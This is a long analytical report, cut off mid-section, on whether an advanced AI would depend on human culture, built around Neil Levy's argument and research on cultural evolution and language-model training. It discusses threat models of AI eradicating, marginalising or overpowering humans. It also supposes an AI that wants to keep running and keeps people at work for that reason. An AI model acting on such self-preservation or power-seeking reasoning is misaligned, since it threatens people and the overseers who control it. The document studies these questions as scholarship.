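# Whether Advanced AI Would Depend on Human Culture

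## The argument and its terms

Debates about advanced AI often concern systems that would be better than people at most kinds of thinking. Such a system might still depend on human culture, meaning the knowledge, skills, norms, language and tools that people acquire from one another. Whether it would depends on where human abilities come from as well as on the machines themselves. The question matters for safety because an AI that needed something from people might have a reason to keep them around.

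In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) argues that AI would need people for their culture. In an endnote, he imagines AIs that are more intelligent than people and keep up with every cultural innovation people make, so that people no longer have an advantage in culture. Even then, Levy sees no threat to human survival or significance. The AIs would need people, he writes, "not as pets or farmed animals, but as flourishing cultural beings", because human culture would be a resource for them.

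The singularity, a loose name for a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, raises two fears, one about human survival and the other about human significance. The fear for survival is better known, and Levy associates it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. AIs that understood the world much better than people do would also have much more power over it, and nothing guarantees that they would value human welfare. They might see people as a danger to eradicate, or they might not care about people and sweep them aside while pursuing something else.

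The fear for significance is different because benevolent AI would not remove it. AIs that valued people could protect them and still leave them with nothing important to do. Human science and mathematics, and very likely human novels, would look feeble next to the machines' work, and people would live as "pampered pets" who could not understand what their keepers were doing for them. So Levy cannot answer both fears by arguing that AI will be kind. He needs a reason for AI to want people alive *and thinking*, and he looks for one in an account of what made humans powerful.

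### Culture, intelligence and mastery

Researchers who study cultural evolution define culture broadly, as information that individuals acquire from others by teaching, imitation or similar means, and that can affect their behaviour. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, quote a standard wording that restricts the learning to "other members of their species", and they point out that many animals have culture in this sense. The restriction works for animals, but it would wrongly imply that an AI which learned everything it knew from people had acquired no culture. In this report, "others" therefore includes things of a different kind from the learner.

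Cumulative culture is a more demanding concept. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reduce it to four conditions: someone changes a behaviour or an artefact, others learn the change from them, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that improvements accumulate. The usual comparison is to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way. After enough cycles, a population has tools and techniques that no member could have invented alone.

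Even pigeons can meet these four conditions. In one experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton review, a homing pigeon learned a route and then flew it with a novice, and the experimenters kept replacing the more experienced bird of the pair with a new one. After five such "generations", the routes were shorter than those of control birds. But the pigeons were improving one thing towards a fixed optimum, the shortest way home. Human culture branches, recombines its branches and creates new things to improve. The car, for example, led to improvements in rubber tyres that nobody could have worked on before. This open-endedness matters for AI because if human culture had a fixed optimum, an AI could learn it once and have no further use for humans.

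Levy uses "human intelligence" to mean the problem-solving power that people have "in virtue of our clever brains", leaving aside what they have learned from others. He thinks it is not very much more impressive than the intelligence of a gorilla or a baboon. He uses "intellectual mastery" to mean what a mind can do with the world, whatever the source of the ability. He never formally defines mastery, but he says in an endnote that human mastery has grown enormously over the last 50,000 years or so, while human intelligence has probably changed far less since the species emerged some 200,000 years ago.

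Levy calls the opposing view the Martian model, after the novel and film *The Martian*, whose stranded hero reasons his way out of trouble. On this model, people run the planet because they are clever, so something cleverer would run it instead. Levy uses his terms to separate two claims about the singularity. He thinks it reasonable to expect machines much more intelligent than people some time this century. He doubts the further claim, about mastery, that those machines would therefore control the fate of humans as people now control the fate of gorillas.

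### How a language model takes in human culture

Levy pictured machines that would first become intelligent and might then enculturate themselves, for instance by reading digitised books and newspapers. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, start with the reading and develop their abilities through it. A language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the program receives stretches of text, most of it by human writers, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). A training procedure compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, then shifts the parameters slightly to make that token likelier. Knowing that cyanide is poisonous, or how an apology usually goes, helps in predicting what people write. After trillions of tokens, the parameters have come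 to encode a lot of this knowledge without anyone programming it in.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the training data along with the models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, with web pages making up 76.1% of the mix and academic PDFs 13.6%. The developers then trained the model on a smaller set rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and on long documents. In post-training, the model learned to respond well rather than merely continue a text. It imitated example answers, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and underwent reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as solving a mathematical problem correctly.

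Post-training uses little data compared with pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. A little training of the right kind can still change a model's behaviour a lot. The human share of the material also shrinks at this stage, since the Olmo team used synthetic data (examples produced by AI systems) to teach step-by-step reasoning. Commercial developers disclose less, but the ingredients look similar. In its public summary of GPT-5.5's training content under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text from publicly available sources, partnerships, human writers and synthetic data.

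Human culture reaches AI models through raters and users as well as through text. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, stress the role of the tens of thousands of people who rate the models' outputs, and of the users whose questions draw something useful out of them. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and call language models "the cultural ratchet made computationally active".

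Levy's terms are harder to apply to a language model than to a person. One can at least try to separate the power of a person's brain from what the person has learned, but a language model gets its general skill and its borrowed knowledge from the same training on the same text. Before training, the model's parameters are random numbers, so it isn't obvious what its intelligence "apart from culture" would refer to. The definitions are still useful for comparing what different systems can do and where they got the ability, but less useful for describing two ingredients inside one model.

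Training also shows why "human culture" has to cover two things. The human record is the culture that people have already written down, recorded or built into artefacts. Continuing human culture is the new ideas, practices and judgements of people now alive. A language model learns from the record up to the date when its developers stopped collecting data, a limit that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Anything later has to reach the model through new training or through material that users and search tools supply.

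Developers continue to collect new human text. Anthropic (2026), in its training-data summary for Claude Opus 5, gives March 2024 to July 2026 as the period of its web crawling. This is evidence that recent human text is worth collecting, but much weaker evidence that a model would reason worse without it, because the need to cover current events and new software would be reason enough to collect it.

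Learning from the cultural record is also different from taking part in the flow of culture. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) grants that current systems have access to cultural transmission, but only "in a limited form". A full participant inherits, reinterprets and extends knowledge within institutions such as courts, where each decision becomes material for the next. How far AI systems already do this is open to dispute. The distinction matters because a record can outlast the people who made it. If AI needed only the record, that need would give it a reason to preserve the record, but not to look after people.

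### The premises

Levy's paper runs as continuous prose, and he doesn't number his claims. Laid out in order, they are these:

1. Human mastery rests on cumulative culture more than on individual intelligence. Well-equipped British explorers died on an Arctic island where the Inuit had long lived, because they lacked the Inuit's accumulated skills.
2. Intelligence without culture reaches less far. A machine that relied on processing power alone would therefore be unlikely to outcompete people intellectually, however clever it was.
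3. AI can acquire culture, and nothing in principle stops it from building a cumulative culture of its own.
4. Collective inquiry works better when the participants differ in their opinions and assumptions, because people are better at finding the faults in one another's theories than in their own.
5. Living humans are an efficient source of that diversity. AI could try to simulate it, but using the diversity that already exists may cost less.
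6. So AI has reason to let humans flourish, at least well enough to go on inquiring into things.
7. AI's innovations will spread to humans, as innovations have often spread even between rival groups, and this will help humans to keep up.

The claims about human success support Levy's conclusion less than their prominence suggests, because they address an AI that has intelligence but no culture. Once he grants that AI can acquire culture, they give no reason to think people would be safe. He expects that AIs could speed up the accumulation of culture, perhaps by running evolutionary models that try out cultural variants much faster than a society can. He allows that the result might be AIs with the power to eliminate or marginalise people. The rest of his argument depends almost entirely on diversity.

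The endnote about flourishing cultural beings needs the diversity argument too. Taken by itself, it doesn't explain why AIs that were more intelligent than people, and just as well informed, could not take over the cultural work as well. The answer has to be that people would think of things, or object to things, that the AIs would not. (Levy considers separately an AI that slows the world's rate of change until existing culture is all it needs, and thinks this highly unlikely.)

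Levy writes that it "may be more efficient" to use existing human diversity than to simulate it, but his next sentence treats this as a fact which *entails* that AIs have reason to keep people in good conditions. The text supports only a conditional claim: if using real human diversity is more efficient than simulating it, AIs have a reason to preserve it. The argument therefore depends heavily on how efficiently AIs can simulate diversity, which is an empirical question whose answer could change as AI improves.

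The conclusion relies on AI's innovations spreading to humans, though this may look like only an added benefit. Levy says that human culture would be worth more to AIs if people did not fall too far behind, although he adds that even ignorant dissent can improve a group's deliberations. He expects AIs to change the shared physical environment by creating new artefacts and new surroundings that support thinking, which people could also use. So people stay useful partly because they keep learning from AI, and AI has reason to keep them partly because they are useful. This loop could sustain itself, but it could also run backwards, with AI having less reason to keep people the further they fall behind.

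Levy writes in his conclusion that he has given nothing "like a decisive argument", and he lists ways in which he could be wrong. Superintelligent machines might solve problems superbly with no cultural support. AI's culture might do people more harm than good and leave them behind. Or AIs might learn to simulate diversity so well that the simulation served them better than the real thing. He asks for detailed modelling of these possibilities, and claims only to have shown that the fear of superintelligence draws on a false picture of human success. This result is modest, because showing that one argument for a conclusion is bad does not show that the conclusion is false. Levy himself notes that an AI might gain power over people by some means that has nothing to do with how people gained theirs, just as humans can outcompete birds without learning to fly.

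Language models prompted related arguments in the following decade. Evans and colleagues reject the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence. They expect the next leap to come from societies of humans and AI agents together, as they think earlier leaps came from larger primate groups, language and writing. "Humans remain in the loop", they write. But this is a forecast and a programme for design, and it doesn't show that a society of AIs alone would lack anything. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers it plausible that AI's own cultural evolution would eventually run much faster than the human kind, since AIs could share what they learn at higher bandwidth than speech and writing allow. It calls how thriving humans would fit into such a world an important and difficult question, but leaves it outside its scope. Levy was trying to answer more or less that question.

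### Three kinds of dependence

People who say that AI depends on human culture may mean different kinds of dependence, most of which give AI no reason to do anything.

Dependence of origin concerns how something came to exist. Olmo 3 would not exist if millions of people had not written web pages and scientific papers, and that will remain true whatever happens to those people now. Similarly, anyone who can read owes something to the Sumerians who kept early written accounts, but does not need any Sumerians to be alive today.

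Dependence of meaning concerns what an AI's words are about. When a language model produces the word "mortgage", the word refers to mortgages because borrowers, banks and courts use it that way and keep the institution going. Philosophers disagree over whether a word needs living users to keep its meaning. If it does, and people vanished, the AI's word would lose its meaning. But mortgages would be gone too, and an AI that wanted to build a bridge or prove a theorem could carry on much as before. The loss of meaning would give the AI a reason to act only if it took away something the AI cared about, such as the ability to reason correctly about its own plans.

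Dependence of supply means that an AI would lose something it values if people stopped producing culture. For example, a medical AI might improve by studying the reports of surgeons who try new techniques. If the surgeons stopped, the AI would still have the old reports, but they would not replace the new ones it would have received. One can test for this dependence by imagining that people are gone but the human record is perfectly preserved, and asking what the AI could no longer get.

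Only dependence of supply, meaning a continuing need for new human ideas, gives an AI a reason to keep people alive. A reason to do something has to rest on a difference that doing it would make, and keeping people alive would keep new ideas arriving but would not change where the AI came from. The AI would weigh the loss of those ideas against the resources needed to keep people alive, and the loss would matter less if it had substitutes. Dependence of supply also doesn't ensure that people would flourish. People depend on farmed animals in this way, and the animals generally do not flourish.

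An AI also has to be an agent to have a reason for doing anything. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models are not agents but cultural technologies, like print, markets and bureaucracies. If that is right, present models may depend on a supply of human culture, much as a newspaper depends on events, but have no stake in whether it continues, though their owners and users would. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle become an agent, and Levy's argument is about systems of that sort, with goals and the power to pursue them.

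AI also depends on people in material ways. Training the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, according to Ettinger and colleagues, and people build such chips, house them and supply their electricity. An AI that wanted to keep running would, for now, have good reason to keep those people at work. But this is a need for labour, which people who never had a new idea could meet and sufficiently capable robots might remove. Levy's claim would have to hold even if machines did all the physical work.

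Levy's argument is attractive because it does not require an AI to share human values or care about people. An AI that loved people would look after them even if it had nothing to learn from them. The argument is meant to apply even to an AI that is indifferent to people, provided it wants to understand more or to solve problems it cannot yet solve. This condition still assumes something about the AI's goals, because an AI that could already achieve its aims would have no use for better ideas, whether from people or from anywhere else.

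## Does human success come from culture or intelligence?

Levy's first premise is that culture did more than intelligence to make people powerful. Anthropology, developmental psychology and laboratory experiments all bear on this historical claim, and much of the evidence is good. His second premise is a prediction that a machine with intelligence but no culture would not achieve much. This is harder to support, because nobody has observed how a mind far more intelligent than a human's manages without culture.

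### Explorers, nardoo and lost kayaks

Levy takes much of his evidence from three theorists of cultural evolution. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) ask readers to imagine being alone in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where the winter months average between −25 °C and −35 °C. Surviving there requires a parka made from the skins of caribou hunted in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. It also requires boots with waterproof seams, a soapstone lamp that burns seal fat, and a way to kill a seal through a hole in the ice. Even a bow is hard to make. The Inuit of the region had only driftwood, horn and antler, so they made short bows and lashed a web of sinew to the back of each to take the strain.

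Sir John Franklin's British expedition actually faced this problem. Franklin was an experienced Arctic traveller, and his two ships carried a select crew, three years of food and an extensive library. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in 1846, and when food ran short the men left them and tried to walk out. All 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd notes in *Culture* that the Inuit have raised their children in the same region for at least 700 years. About fifty years after Franklin's expedition, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island. He sought out the local Netsilik Inuit, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

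Levy adds an Australian case. In 1861 members of the Burke and Wills expedition accepted cakes that Aboriginal people had made from the seeds of the nardoo plant. The explorers looked down on their hosts, refused further help and started making the cakes themselves. They had seen their hosts grind the seeds and mix them with water, but they left out the roasting that came first. Their cakes satisfied their hunger but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths. They could not tell from the taste that a step was missing.

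Each of these disasters is a single case, and other things also went wrong. Franklin's men may have had lead poisoning from their tinned food, and there were 129 of them to feed in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups. They also had a culture of their own, that of the British navy, but it was poorly suited to the Arctic.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are better evidence because they were living in their own environment. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew most, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found them without kayaks, bows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. They could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful fish in their streams. They remembered the tools, but for about forty years they could not work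 out how to make them. Then Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their shrinking population began to grow.

All of these comparisons vary culture and hold intelligence roughly constant, since Franklin's sailors were presumably about as clever as the Netsilik. They clearly show that culture matters, but intelligence barely varies in them, so they can't show that it matters little. We would need a different kind of evidence to support Levy's remark that human problem-solving power is not very much more impressive than a gorilla's.

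### Why children copy what chimpanzees correct

Levy cites a comparison of children with chimpanzees by the psychologists Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello. An experimenter used a rake, tines down, to pull in sweets that were out of reach, though many slipped through the gaps. By Levy's account, the chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, which lost fewer sweets, whereas the children tended to copy the poor technique. Boyd and colleagues describe similar experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box and includes some steps that visibly do nothing. Children in both small-scale and Western societies copy those steps too, while chimpanzees mostly leave them out.

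Copying can make children worse at getting sweets, but it could still help explain human success, because a child who copies everything also copies steps whose purpose nobody can see, such as roasting nardoo. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but the amounts that do harm over the years are too small to taste, so a cook who relied on her own senses would stop too early. But according to research reviewed in *It's not who you know*, young children also take up more efficient solutions, and they choose when to copy and when to explore. The rake experiment therefore shows a strong human tendency to copy, but it is weak evidence about how much reasoning people can do when they want to.

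Boyd and colleagues argue that copying does not benefit a population if its only advantage is that it takes less effort than finding things out. Suppose, for illustration, that the right behaviour brings a benefit of 10 and the effort of discovering it takes away 4, so that someone who learns alone ends up with 6. The first imitators avoid that effort and get nearly 10, so natural selection favours imitation and it spreads. But imitators then copy other imitators, and more of what they copy dates from before the environment last changed. When copied behaviour is right only 60% of the time, imitators also average 6, and imitation stops spreading. Everyone now averages 6, as they did before anyone imitated.

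Culture makes the whole population better off only if it improves the behaviour available to copy. People can improve it by working things out when the evidence is clear and copying when it isn't, or by making small changes to something they inherited, such as a bow, which is much easier than designing one from nothing. They can also copy the most successful people and combine what they learn. A hunter might copy the best bowmaker at home for the shape of his bow and the best hunter in the next community for how to plait its sinew. The result could be better than any earlier bow, even though nobody had invented anything.

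The kayak keel came from both this sort of luck and deliberate thought. Hunters in West Greenland could not use guns from their kayaks, because the boats veered off while they took aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't work, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder, which worked badly. Younger men copied him, but their versions were crude, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders turned out to steady the boat, and small improvements continued for another fifty years. Reimer understood the problem and had sensible ideas about it, but the solution also depended on having European ships to copy and on the younger men's embarrassment about their rudders.

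### Pinker's cognitive niche

The main rival account starts with the puzzle of why evolution would give foragers minds capable of science and philosophy. Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, takes the puzzle from Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin and thought that it could not explain abstract intelligence. Pinker answers that reasoning was useful long before anyone did science. Plants evolve poisons and animals evolve speed or armour, but these defences take many generations to change. People can reason about how the poison or the animal works and devise a way round it within a lifetime. Pinker calls this way of living the cognitive niche, a term from the anthropologists Tooby and DeVore.

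Levy's name for this view, the Martian model, is a bit unfair. The hero of *The Martian* is alone on a planet, while Pinker puts cooperation and language alongside technical know-how and says that people get their tools "both by individual discovery and learning from others". He too credits the Inuit's spread into the far north mostly to parkas, kayaks and harpoons. He also describes how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters smoke the burrow, seal its other entrances and listen at the ground. Once, after this had failed several times, a man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the hole and twirled it so that the others could hear where to dig. Pinker says that the hunters inherited some of this reasoning from earlier generations and improvised some of it.

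The two accounts differ more sharply over whether people understand what they inherit. As Boyd and colleagues read the cognitive niche theory, somebody works out why a technique is good and shares that understanding along with the technique. On their own account, techniques can develop beyond what any of their users understand. They give the example of women in Fiji who avoid certain fish during pregnancy and breastfeeding. The fish often carry toxins, so the taboos work, but the women give quite different reasons for them. Similarly, people in the Americas learned to enjoy chilli peppers, even though they hurt to eat. The peppers probably protected them against germs in meat, though they knew nothing about germs.

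These examples do favour the cultural account, but in all of them the causal connection is hard to see, because the poison acts slowly or the germ is invisible. Reasoning probably matters more where causes are easier to see, as with a knotted vine, whose purpose is obvious to anyone.

Other researchers doubt that we can neatly separate the contributions of culture and intelligence. Whiten and Erdal, in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, call explanations based on intelligence and technology "compelling, yet insufficient", and add cooperation, egalitarianism, the ability to read other minds, language and culture. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, think that the foraging way of life, with its mobile camps and cooperation among unrelated people, came first. On their account, the mental abilities that culture relies on, including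 innovation, evolved as adaptations to that social life. If so, human intelligence is partly a product of culture, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two made people successful.

### Wheels and Tasmanians

In a 2019 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a technology can improve without its users understanding it. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes the wheel they used, which runs down a sloping track and has a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Participants place the weights to make the wheel as fast as possible. They work in chains of five, and each person sees the previous person's results. The physics isn't obvious to most people. Weights close to the hub help the wheel gain speed, and an uneven arrangement can give it a better start.

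The wheels got faster along the chains, but participants' understanding didn't improve. Derex and colleagues tested it by asking them to predict which of two wheels would be faster. In another version of the experiment, participants could write down a theory for the next person. The theories didn't improve understanding overall, and they tended to narrow what later participants tried.

A review of such work, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, concludes that people can accumulate improvements without accurate causal understanding, as long as they copy selectively from successful solutions. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* discusses the first wheel study alongside another that used the same kind of wheel and found that people who understood the technology improved it more. The two results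 are compatible, since understanding can help without being necessary. The wheel is also unusually easy to learn from, because it has only four weights to move and people get a clear time after every run. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* says that causal reasoning enabled beginners in a basket-making experiment to plan a basket, and people working alone to refine their designs.

Understanding probably matters most when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that someone who copies a technique without knowing why it works may do well until the usual materials run out, and then not know which parts of the technique can change. This suggests a more intelligent learner could get more out of inherited techniques than the people who developed them did.

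A separate debate concerns how many people it takes to keep a culture going. Boyd and colleagues cite Tasmania, where the tool kit became simpler after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia. In 2004 Joseph Henrich, one of the three, proposed a model to explain the loss. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few happen to be better, and one of those people becomes the next generation's model. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

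Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows only if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is how far the most likely copy falls short of the original and β measures how widely the copies vary. If α is seven times β, the population needs about 616 learners to avoid decline. For a harder skill, with α nine times β, it needs about 4,550. Henrich argued that isolation left too few Tasmanians to sustain their more difficult skills.

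Critics have attacked both the model and its use. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that foragers' tool kits depend on the demands of the environment rather than population size, so simpler tools in Tasmania need not mean lost ability. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that the model makes unrealistic assumptions, such as that all learners find and copy the best performer, and that archaeology shows no consistent link between population size and complexity. The *Trade-offs* review reports that larger or partially connected groups do accumulate more in laboratory experiments. Henrich's mechanism could therefore work, but what happened in Tasmania is unsettled. The Polar Inuit are a safer example of loss because the cause, an epidemic, is known.

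### What is distinctive about human culture

Levy, like most writers on the subject, attributes the human advantage to *cumulative* culture. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman challenged this in a 2024 paper, where they argued that human culture is "uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative". They compared human culture with animal cultures and with the non-genetic ways parents affect their offspring. They concluded that neither accumulation nor faithful copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain human dominance.

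Not everyone accepts the comparison with animals. *The transition from animal to human culture* holds that animal traditions may spread and persist but generally do not improve, though it also describes human culture as open-ended. The evidence that human culture accumulates also has weaknesses. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that researchers infer growing complexity from counts of scientific achievements or from inventions that build on earlier ones, neither of which shows it. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, says that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of creatures that lack cultural learning. Termites, for example, build fairly elaborate mounds. The paper argues that the advantage of cultural evolution is its speed.

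Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes two processes that are both called "cumulative." People can get better at exploiting the natural phenomena they already use, as bowmakers do when they get more spring out of wood, or they can start using new phenomena, as the inventors of gunpowder did. Derex thinks human culture is open-ended because of the second process. His wheel experiment tests only improvement within a fixed set of phenomena, so it doesn't show how far people could get without understanding when they have to find a new one to exploit.

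This makes the comparison with apes look less favourable to Levy. Morgan and Feldman suggest that culture's open-endedness depends on the human ability to hold in mind long sequences of steps, with smaller goals inside larger ones. If they are right, a seemingly modest difference between ape and human minds had an enormous effect on what culture could become, and a difference between human and machine minds might also have an enormous effect.

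### Alice and Bob

Several writers on AI have used the cultural account of human success to argue against the fear of superintelligence. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which lists gaps in the usual argument that AI threatens human existence, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power depends on intelligence, but mostly that of other people whose discoveries reached him. It also depends on systems such as banks and the internet that help millions of people coordinate. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence without these discoveries and systems gets one "nearly nothing".

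Her stronger point concerns an AI that does have access to society. A person twice as clever as everyone else can buy a larger share of the same technology, but doesn't get technology twice as good, because any one person adds almost nothing to the total. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptionally clever mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace says that anyone who expects a somewhat superhuman AI to produce better weapons by itself is off "by a factor of about a hundred thousand". She adds that people with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

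This is a good argument against a lone AI slightly above the human level taking over the world in a week. It is weaker against a large number of AIs, as Grace recognises. She writes that the results of greater intelligence probably won't look like a society's achievements unless the AI is itself "a society-scale entity". A developer can run many copies of a model at once, so an AI workforce of that size is plausible.

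Grace also guesses that AI systems are better than people at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating. If power comes from culture and coordination, an AI that is better at using both is more dangerous than one that is only clever. She therefore thinks the cultural account leaves AI at least as likely to outperform humans as the usual story does. AI's position in society might still hold it back. Bob's power also depends on what others let him do, and people could deny AI systems property, legal rights or positions of authority. But that protection would come from human decisions, not from AI's need for human culture.

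AI researcher François Chollet had made a broader argument in 2017, in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, AI designs better AI, which designs better AI still. Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and that a brain alone can realise little of its potential. He wrote that people with extremely high IQs seldom achieve as much as their scores would suggest, because their circumstances limit them. He thought civilisation does improve itself, but gradually and against growing obstacles, and he expected AI to join that process rather than break away from it.

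Yudkowsky published a long reply the same year, and chimpanzees are central to the disagreement. A human child gains far more than a chimpanzee from growing up among books and schools. Differences in brains therefore matter even on Chollet's view, because they determine what a creature can do with the civilisation around it. This also weakens Chollet's evidence from IQ and Grace's earnings figures. Both compare people with other people, who all have much the same kind of brain, so we can learn little from them about what a mind well outside the human range could do.

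Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Grace's whole essay in a few lines on Twitter. He replied to this part that ribosomes, the tiny structures in living cells that assemble proteins, show that "cognition-bound superpowers exist". He seems to mean that matter can do things human engineers cannot yet imitate because they don't know how. That is a fair reason to think a great deal of power remains undiscovered, but it doesn't show whether a very intelligent machine could discover it by thinking alone or would also need a long programme of experiments, as the builders of the atomic bomb did.

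### Limits that machines may not share

People may rely on culture so heavily because of weaknesses that a machine could lack. They think slowly, copy each other badly, and die after some decades, taking what they know with them. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* adds that knowledge takes more time and effort to acquire as a culture accumulates more of it. A student of physics today has to master centuries of work before adding to it. Once a language model has learned that work, its developer can copy the model exactly, so the copies don't have to learn it again. In Henrich's model, exact copying reduces both α and β to zero, so nothing gets lost, however small the population, but nothing improves by lucky error either. Improvements would have to come from deliberate search.

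Levy takes this worry seriously. Human reasoners look for evidence that favours their own views, and a group can correct for this by dividing the work of criticism. A machine's designers could instead build it to look equally hard for evidence against its own views. Humans also use heuristics, quick rules that trade accuracy for speed, and a fast enough machine might not need to make that trade. One of Levy's answers is that some biases may be useful in groups, a point that belongs with his argument about diversity, and the other is about relevance.

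Nothing fixes in advance which facts matter to a decision. When someone chooses a restaurant, the price and the food matter, but so might the weather, the distance to wherever they are going next, and whether they need to go there at all. Levy includes even the phase of the moon among the facts that might matter. He quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who said that in principle "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only we could think of ways to connect them. Every reasoner therefore needs a way to identify what is relevant and a rule for when to stop looking.

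Faster processors wouldn't solve this. Suppose a machine examined every combination of the facts that might matter. Twenty facts give about a million combinations, and sixty give more than a billion billion. Each additional fact doubles the number, so doubling the machine's speed lets it consider just one more fact in the same time.

The argument succeeds in showing that no machine could check everything, so even a superintelligence would need shortcuts. But Levy also needs those shortcuts to come from culture, or at least to leave gaps that culture fills, and the argument about relevance doesn't establish this. A machine could learn from its own trial and error which facts tend to matter. A language model already learns a good deal about relevance from human text, where writers on restaurants mention prices far more often than the moon, but this makes it dependent on what people have already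 written. The shortcuts might still give a machine blind spots that other minds could point out, which would make diversity useful to it, but whether those minds would have to be human is a separate question.

Greater capacity could also reduce the value of learning from others. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* finds that social learning takes root reliably only among agents of middling capacity relative to the demands of their environment. Agents with too little information don't give one another useful signals, and agents with a lot of information "don't really need" social learning. A superintelligence might therefore not need it either. But the paper treats humans as a possible exception, since they are highly capable and still learn a huge share of what they know from others. It also notes that humans keep modifying their own environment.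 An AI with large ambitions might do the same and keep setting itself problems that exceed its capacity.

Levy relies on a similar idea about change. Theorists of cultural evolution have usually held that imitation is worthwhile when the environment changes at a moderate pace, because very stable conditions favour instinct and very unstable ones make old solutions useless. Levy expects AI to speed up change, and hopes that mass media and the internet will let human imitation keep pace. A simulation in *Social learning and memory* (Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler, 2023) gives this hope some support. When simulated learners could remember and forget, high rates of social learning supported rapid adaptation however quickly the environment changed. But a machine with access to the human record would have an abundant memory of old solutions. Levy says that in a changing world AIs could not do without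 "the further development of cumulative culture". This seems right, but it doesn't follow that humans would have to develop it.

The explorers help show how far the premise holds once AI can read the human record. Levy's machine that relies on processing power alone is in Franklin's position or a worse one, since Franklin had a library, though it was no use to him because it didn't contain what the Netsilik knew. A language model is closer to Amundsen, because its training data can include detailed accounts of Inuit clothing, seal hunting and snow houses, along with a great deal of what other peoples have written down. Some skills may be lost when they are put into words, and Amundsen learned his from living teachers. But in two winters he learned enough to use those skills in Antarctica, thousands of miles from his teachers, to beat a British party to the South Pole.

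## Can AI learn without new human culture?

An AI that had read the human record could do without people, as Amundsen left his teachers, for as long as the record stayed useful. Levy admits one case in which it would, where AIs somehow slowed the world's rate of change almost to nothing. The AIs would already have the techniques that people had recorded in books, journals and newspapers, and they would gain almost nothing from later human inventions, because new techniques would add little in a static world. With the same culture as people and more intelligence, they would also have greater mastery.

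Levy doubts that this would happen, because he expects AI to speed up change, which would make the record outdated. He also points out that the scenario is circular, because the AIs would need enormous power to freeze the world, and freezing the world was supposed to give them that power.

The exception may matter more than Levy allows, because some subjects already change little or not at all. A correct proof in number theory stays correct, and the rules of Go hardly change, whereas a guide to a piece of software can be wrong within a year. An AI that cared only about number theory would never need to update what it had read. It might still want theorems that nobody had proved yet, but these would add to its knowledge rather than replace anything out of date.

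### A toy model of stale knowledge

Imagine that an AI's useful knowledge is a single quantity, K, which changes from one year to the next like this:

K(next) = (1 − d)K + h + a

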